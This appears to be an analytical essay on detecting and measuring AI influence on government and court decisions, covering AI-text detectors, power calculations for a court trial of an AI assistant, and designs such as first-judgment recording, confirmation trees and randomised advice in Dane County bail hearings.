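Researchers who can't see how officials work can still look for AI-written text in public documents. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged almost nothing from 2021, but by early 2026 it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American sources and 7% in the Chinese ones. The increase was statistically significant in four of the ten sources.

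China's internet regulator (13%) and science ministry (11%) had two of the highest Chinese shares, and the US Army journal *Military Review* had the highest American one (10%). The White House science office showed no sign of AI use, but its 2026 sample had only five documents. Pangram helped fund the study. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found a strong increase in such content in Britain and Sweden, using its own detector, and reports that the writers consistently failed to disclose their use of AI.

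Most of this work on American courts concerns what people file. *Pro Se Automation* reports on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

A flagged share is not the true share, because detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that an uncorrected detector put the amount of AI text online substantially too high in the years before commercial chatbots. The usual correction is:

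true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The one flagged complaint in 800 suggests a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, so false alarms can't explain the rise to 18%. The detection rate is harder to establish. If the detector flags 90% of AI-written complaints, the true share in 2026 was about 20%. If it flags only half, the true share was about 36%.

AI use is harder to detect in legal text because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and many standard phrases, as Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. The Stanford researchers recalibrated their detectors with filings that certainly involved AI because they cited cases that do not exist. Their estimate of the share of Santa Clara complaints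 involving AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. *The New Pro Se* (2026) set its threshold using complaints from before AI, and describes its measure as a proxy for AI-style drafting, not a direct detector of AI use.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would show only who wrote the words. Rajendhran and colleagues asked 17 computer scientists to write 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 8% of the results as AI, although every plot came from a model. When a model wrote documents from detailed human outlines, Pangram flagged 92%. The researchers' own detector, which reads outlines instead of the full text, flagged 68% of the stories with AI plots and 7% of the documents with human ideas. A similar detector might eventually help with judicial opinions, though the researchers did not build theirs for that purpose. Such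 a detector couldn't show that a judge would have decided differently without the AI.

AI-text detectors are particularly unsuited to the way American judges use AI. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) notes that 15.5% of the federal judges surveyed used it to review documents and 7.3% to summarise text or audio, but only 1.8% to draft documents that the court files. A summary that leaves out an important fact can change a ruling that contains no AI text. A detector would also flag an opinion that a judge had AI polish after finishing it, even though the AI had no influence on the result.

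### A protocol for one court

Suppose a criminal court has 20 judges, assigns cases at random and imprisons half of its defendants. The judges' imprisonment rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The court is about to introduce an AI assistant and wants to know whether it will reduce this spread by a third, to 6.7 points. That would happen if every judge followed the same recommendation in a random third of cases.

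For at least a year before introducing the assistant, the court should record the judge, date, offence, criminal history and sentence in every case, along with the authorities cited and any template used. After introducing it, the court should also save the assistant's output and version, and record what the judge used it for. Where possible, judges should record a provisional decision before they see the assistant's output. The court then assigns the assistant by lottery to ten judges for the first year and to the other ten afterwards.

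The number of cases needed depends on the comparison. If *J* judges each decide *n* cases, the estimated variance of their imprisonment rates has a sampling variance of approximately:

(4vτ² + 2v²) ÷ (J − 1)

Here τ is the real spread and *v* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is the variance due to chance. When the real spread falls from 10 points to 6.7, its variance falls from 0.01 to 0.0044. A study has an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level if the difference is about 2.8 times its standard error. The table shows this calculation for the court and for a third approach that uses identical files.

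| Comparison | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| All 20 judges before and after the assistant | About 8,400 (210 per judge in each period) |
| Ten judges with the assistant and ten without, before and after | About 40,000 (1,000 per judge in each period) |
| All 20 judges on identical files, half of them with the assistant for each file | 120 in theory, but 600 would be safer |

The first comparison is feasible, but it can't separate the assistant's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The second can separate them, but few courts have enough cases for it. Both calculations assume that the judges' habits would otherwise have stayed the same, and they apply only to these 20 judges. To draw conclusions about judges in general by comparing groups after the assistant arrived, the court would need about 50 judges in each group, even with unlimited cases.

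The court needs far less data if all its judges sentence the same files, because differences between cases no longer add to the spread of sentences. For each file, the court picks ten of its 20 judges at random to see the assistant's advice, and all 20 write down a sentence in months. If sentences followed a bell curve, six files would be enough to detect a fall of a third in their spread. Real sentences are lopsided, with a few very long terms, so the court should analyse their logarithms and use about 30 files. The judges in the 1974 experiment sentenced 30 files in six weeks.

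In ten of the files, the decision should depend on a legal question that has a clear answer but that the assistant gets wrong, such as which of two sentencing provisions applies. If 20% of judges make that mistake unaided and 40% make it after seeing the advice, about 80 decisions in each group would be enough to detect the difference, and ten files provide 100. The other 20 files can show whether the judges' sentences move closer together, and whether they still give different sentences to different defendants.

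Judges may take more care over an exercise than over real cases, or rely on the assistant more because nobody will go to prison. The court should therefore check the results against its ordinary records, although only larger changes will show up there. Judges may also carry habits from the assistant into the files they decide without it, as trainees who learned to read lung scans with AI apparently did. Having judges decide the first 15 files before the assistant is introduced would give the court a baseline free of that effect.

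## Ways to keep the information while using AI

If a court finds that its judges are converging on an AI assistant's answers, it can keep using the assistant but change when judges see the answers, how many answers they see, or in which cases they see any.

### Recording a judgment before the AI answers

The simplest safeguard is to have experts record their own judgment before they see any AI output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that would hide the AI's answer until the accountant had entered a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. A bail judge using similar software might enter "release, steady job, 70%".

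With records of judges' first judgments, a court could still calculate how much its judges differ, see which questions divide them and find cases where the AI contradicts most of them. Pauling and colleagues found the software's mistakes in the fracture study this way. But a first judgment that the judge later changes has no consequences for researchers to observe, so first judgments can't replace the evidence that leniency designs use.

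People's judgments seem to stay more independent when they decide before seeing the AI's advice. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged a series of defendants and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after they decided. Incorrect support influenced their judgments, particularly when it came first. But even a judgment made before seeing the AI's advice may be less independent if the person trained with AI. Trainees who had learned to read lung scans with AI may have shared slightly more errors afterwards, even when they worked without it.

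People who have already decided may also be too slow to accept good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether making a first estimate reduces harmful reliance on AI or reinforces a wrong first view. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten earlier datasets together, and its results suggest that a first estimate can do both. When the AI contradicted people's own choice, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

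### Bringing in a second person

Berger and colleagues suggest a hybrid confirmation tree, in which people do not have to weigh the AI's advice. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The tree is then right with probability:

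ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

The three terms cover, in order, the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time and needs a second person in 38 cases out of 100.

To test the tree on real judgments, Berger and colleagues used 41,809 choices that 1,229 people had made without AI. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They paired these people in every possible way and compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points. It also did better in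 11 of 16 comparisons involving an AI that explained its advice. It did worse in three, all about spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

The next table applies their average figures to 1,000 cases. The person and the AI disagree in about 340 of them.

| | AI as adviser | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right (210 cases): errors corrected | 71 | 149 |
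| Person right, AI wrong (130 cases): right answers lost | 26 | 69 |
| Net gain over one person alone | 45 | 80 |

The tree corrected twice as many errors but lost more than twice as many right answers. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time, probably because such cases were hard for people too. On cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people without it. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The tree is weakest on errors that judges share with the AI, because nobody else looks at a case when the first judge and the AI make the same mistake. A court mainly worried about those errors has reason to hesitate before using it.

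The hybrid confirmation tree compares more favourably with a majority vote of three people. On six datasets, it was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *The hybrid confirmation tree*). The advantage shrinks as people's errors become more like the AI's. Judges who learned the law with the same assistant might therefore confirm its mistakes even without seeing its answer in the case.

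Neither paper reports a live trial. The people whose choices broke ties did not know they were doing so, and a judge who knew that two earlier opinions conflicted might take more care. The tree works only for questions with two possible answers, so it suits bail better than sentencing. It required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so a court could save its best judges for that role. When a highly accurate person broke the ties, the least accurate third of people gained 17 points more from the tree than from AI advice.

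In return, the court would have a first judgment made without AI influence in every case. If it assigned first judges to cases at random, it could still compare how severe the judges were. It would have second opinions only on cases where the first judge and the AI disagreed, so it could not use them to estimate how often judges disagree in general.

### Consulting several AI systems

Showing a judge several AI answers is cheaper than finding a second judge. When the AIs disagree, the judge can see that the question may be contestable. *More Isn't Always Better* tested how many AIs to show. In the main experiment, 260 people recruited online each made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Every AI was right on exactly 35 of the 50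 cases.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. On reoffending, the task closest to a court's work, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

People resisted advisers more often when the advisers were split than when they were unanimous. The difference was largest on incomes, where people kept 60% of their right answers when most but not all advisers disagreed with them, and 21% when all did. One participant said that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". With five advisers, a four-to-one split helped people improve their first answers, but a three-to-two split did not.

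The advisers were simple statistical models, which the researchers chose to be equally accurate but to differ on individual cases. Leading language models share many of their errors, so their agreement would deserve less trust. Using several advisers also doesn't show what judges would have thought without them.

### Giving AI to a random half of cases

A court can keep some decisions free of AI by choosing at random which cases receive it. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Shortly after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to require cash bail. The county was introducing the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the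 scores into a recommendation. The judge and the lawyers saw the scores and the recommendation in only half the hearings.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, all decided by one judge. They could calculate the AI's recommendation in every case, so they could also compare it with decisions the judge made without seeing it.

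| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and formula agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose signature bond, formula cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, formula signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Signature bonds overall | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The Harvard Gazette article *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the judge in the trial went against the AI in slightly more than 30% of cases. That figure matches the hearings in which the judge could not see the recommendation. When the judge could see it, the rate was 24.5%, so seeing the advice reduced disagreement by a little under a fifth. The share of signature bonds hardly changed, because the advice moved some decisions towards signature bonds and others away from them.

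Giving the judge advice at random also avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings with advice and 1,000 without. Without advice, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 140 commit new crimes. With advice, the judge releases 680, of whom 125 commit new crimes, so the advice prevents 15 mistaken releases. Nobody knows how many people in each group would commit no new crimes if released, but random assignment makes the two numbers about equal. The judge releases 555 of these people with advice and 560 without, so about five more face unnecessary cash bail when the judge has advice. On balance, the advice prevents about ten errors per 1,000 hearings.

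In the real data, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for the error rate of the formula acting alone, because some people it would have released had received cash bail. Even so, the formula clearly imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. They preferred the judge to the formula if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that led to a new crime. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when it made recommendations from the same facts. Greiner told Harvard Gazette that the formula seemed to have been "set to be too harsh", which the county could correct.

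These results come from one judge and about 40% of the trial's cases. But the lottery itself provides a comparison, so a court can learn whether an AI's advice helps even when its judges no longer differ.

The lottery is much less useful for measuring what bail does to people. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, their summary of the final results, that among people who scored five out of six for new crime, the advice cut the share given signature bonds from 58% to 45%. By the formula for leniency designs, estimating the effect of cash bail from that 13-point shift with a standard error of two points would take about 148,000 hearings of such people. A court whose judges' release rates have a standard deviation of 10 points would need 62,500 hearings for the same precision.

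Judges may also respond differently to advice they see in only some cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the Dane County judge saw the scores only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wanted to treat everyone consistently might have ignored the scores, but might have followed them if they had appeared in every case. The trial could then underestimate the convergence that full adoption would cause. A larger court could test this by giving some judges advice in a quarter of their cases and others in three quarters.

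A trial can also show where advice is worth giving. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the best simple rule would show the recommendation only for people with a warning flag for violent crime and fairly high scores on the other two risks. This would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point, but the judge would decide most cases without the recommendation.

### Displaying competing answers and logging departures

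A judge who asks a chatbot a question normally sees one answer, even if the same system would give a different one a minute later. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, described asking two chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. ChatGPT's answer supported that reading, and Google Bard's was more equivocal. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman asked two models the question ten times each in March 2025. GPT-4's answer was yes or leaned yes every time, and the answer from Bard's successor, Gemini 1.5, leaned no every time.

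Nielsen and colleagues used ChainForge, a free tool that sends a question to several models, in several wordings and as many times as the user likes, and saves the results with the date. Judge Newsom had copied the models' answers into an appendix by hand, and by the time the court published his opinion, Google had replaced Bard, one of the models he had used. Nielsen and colleagues also suggest displaying the citations from several answers side by side, with the differences highlighted. A precedent that appeared in only one answer out of ten would remain visible, which would help with the narrowing of sources that worries lawyers most. For long documents, they prefer highlighting the important passages to replacing the text with a summary, so that the judge can still read the passages the software did not highlight.

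They demonstrate these tools but don't measure how they affect judges' rulings. More answers also mean more reading. Thirty answers to one question about the meaning of "physically restrained" came to nearly 2,000 words, though software can colour matching sentences to speed up the comparison. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where it may be least reliable. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues have suggested asking a model for the strongest arguments on both sides, but Nielsen and colleagues fear that doing this in an ordinary chat window could still anchor the judge.

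The court could also log the AI's advice, the judge's decision and the reason for any difference. Supervisors would see from the log where the AI fails and which judges outperform it. Nielsen and colleagues report that around 10% of judges did so in research by Angelova and colleagues.

The effect of a log depends largely on who reads it. In China, judges must justify departures from the software's recommendations to court leaders, so following the software is easier. A court that wants to learn from departures should also ask for reasons in a sample of agreements, so that agreeing doesn't save work. It should also keep judges' names from anyone who decides on promotions. If judges expected departures to count against them, they might enter first judgments that matched what they expected the AI to recommend, and the court would lose its evidence of disagreement.

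### Time, fairness and the risk of worse decisions

Recording first judgments takes time, and many courts adopt AI to save time. A judge who hears 40 short matters a day and spends two minutes on each record would spend 80 minutes a day recording. Recording a random tenth of cases would take eight minutes and still let the court measure disagreement, but it would not protect the other cases from anchoring. Busy courts may need that protection most, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made medical professionals' judgments shift further towards an AI's predictions. Losing parties would also want to see any first judgment in their favour, so a court would have to decide in advance whether they could use it on appeal.

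Litigants may object to being in a comparison group. The justification in Dane County was that nobody knew whether the formula helped, and chance already decides which judge hears a case in many courts. That justification gets weaker as evidence accumulates. The need for secrecy is another difficulty, because the analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues assumes that the advice affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. A court could announce the experiment without telling defendants which group they were in, but their lawyers might tell them, since lawyers in Dane County also saw the scores.

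The most serious objection is that judges may decide worse without AI, though the Dane County trial found no sign of this. Griffin and colleagues report new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the advice and 27% without it, and no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. But the scores did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk people, and bail seemed to deter only about 5% of those arrested, so even a perfect formula might have changed little.

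Withholding a better assistant would do more harm, since the pathologists in the larynx experiment missed more cancers without AI. A hospital could have its doctors record a first judgment in every case and then show them the AI's answer, so that no patient went without its help. But doctors who knew they would see the AI's answer might put less effort into the first judgment. To prevent this, the software could withhold the answer in a small random share of cases, so that any first judgment might be final.

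Suppose an institution decides 10,000 cases a year and errs in 20% of them without AI and 15% with it. Withholding the AI in 5% of cases would cause about 25 additional errors a year. If the institution later learned which decisions were wrong, it would have roughly a 78% chance of detecting the AI's benefit from that year's cases. A court could justify those 25 errors more easily in parking fine cases than in detention cases.
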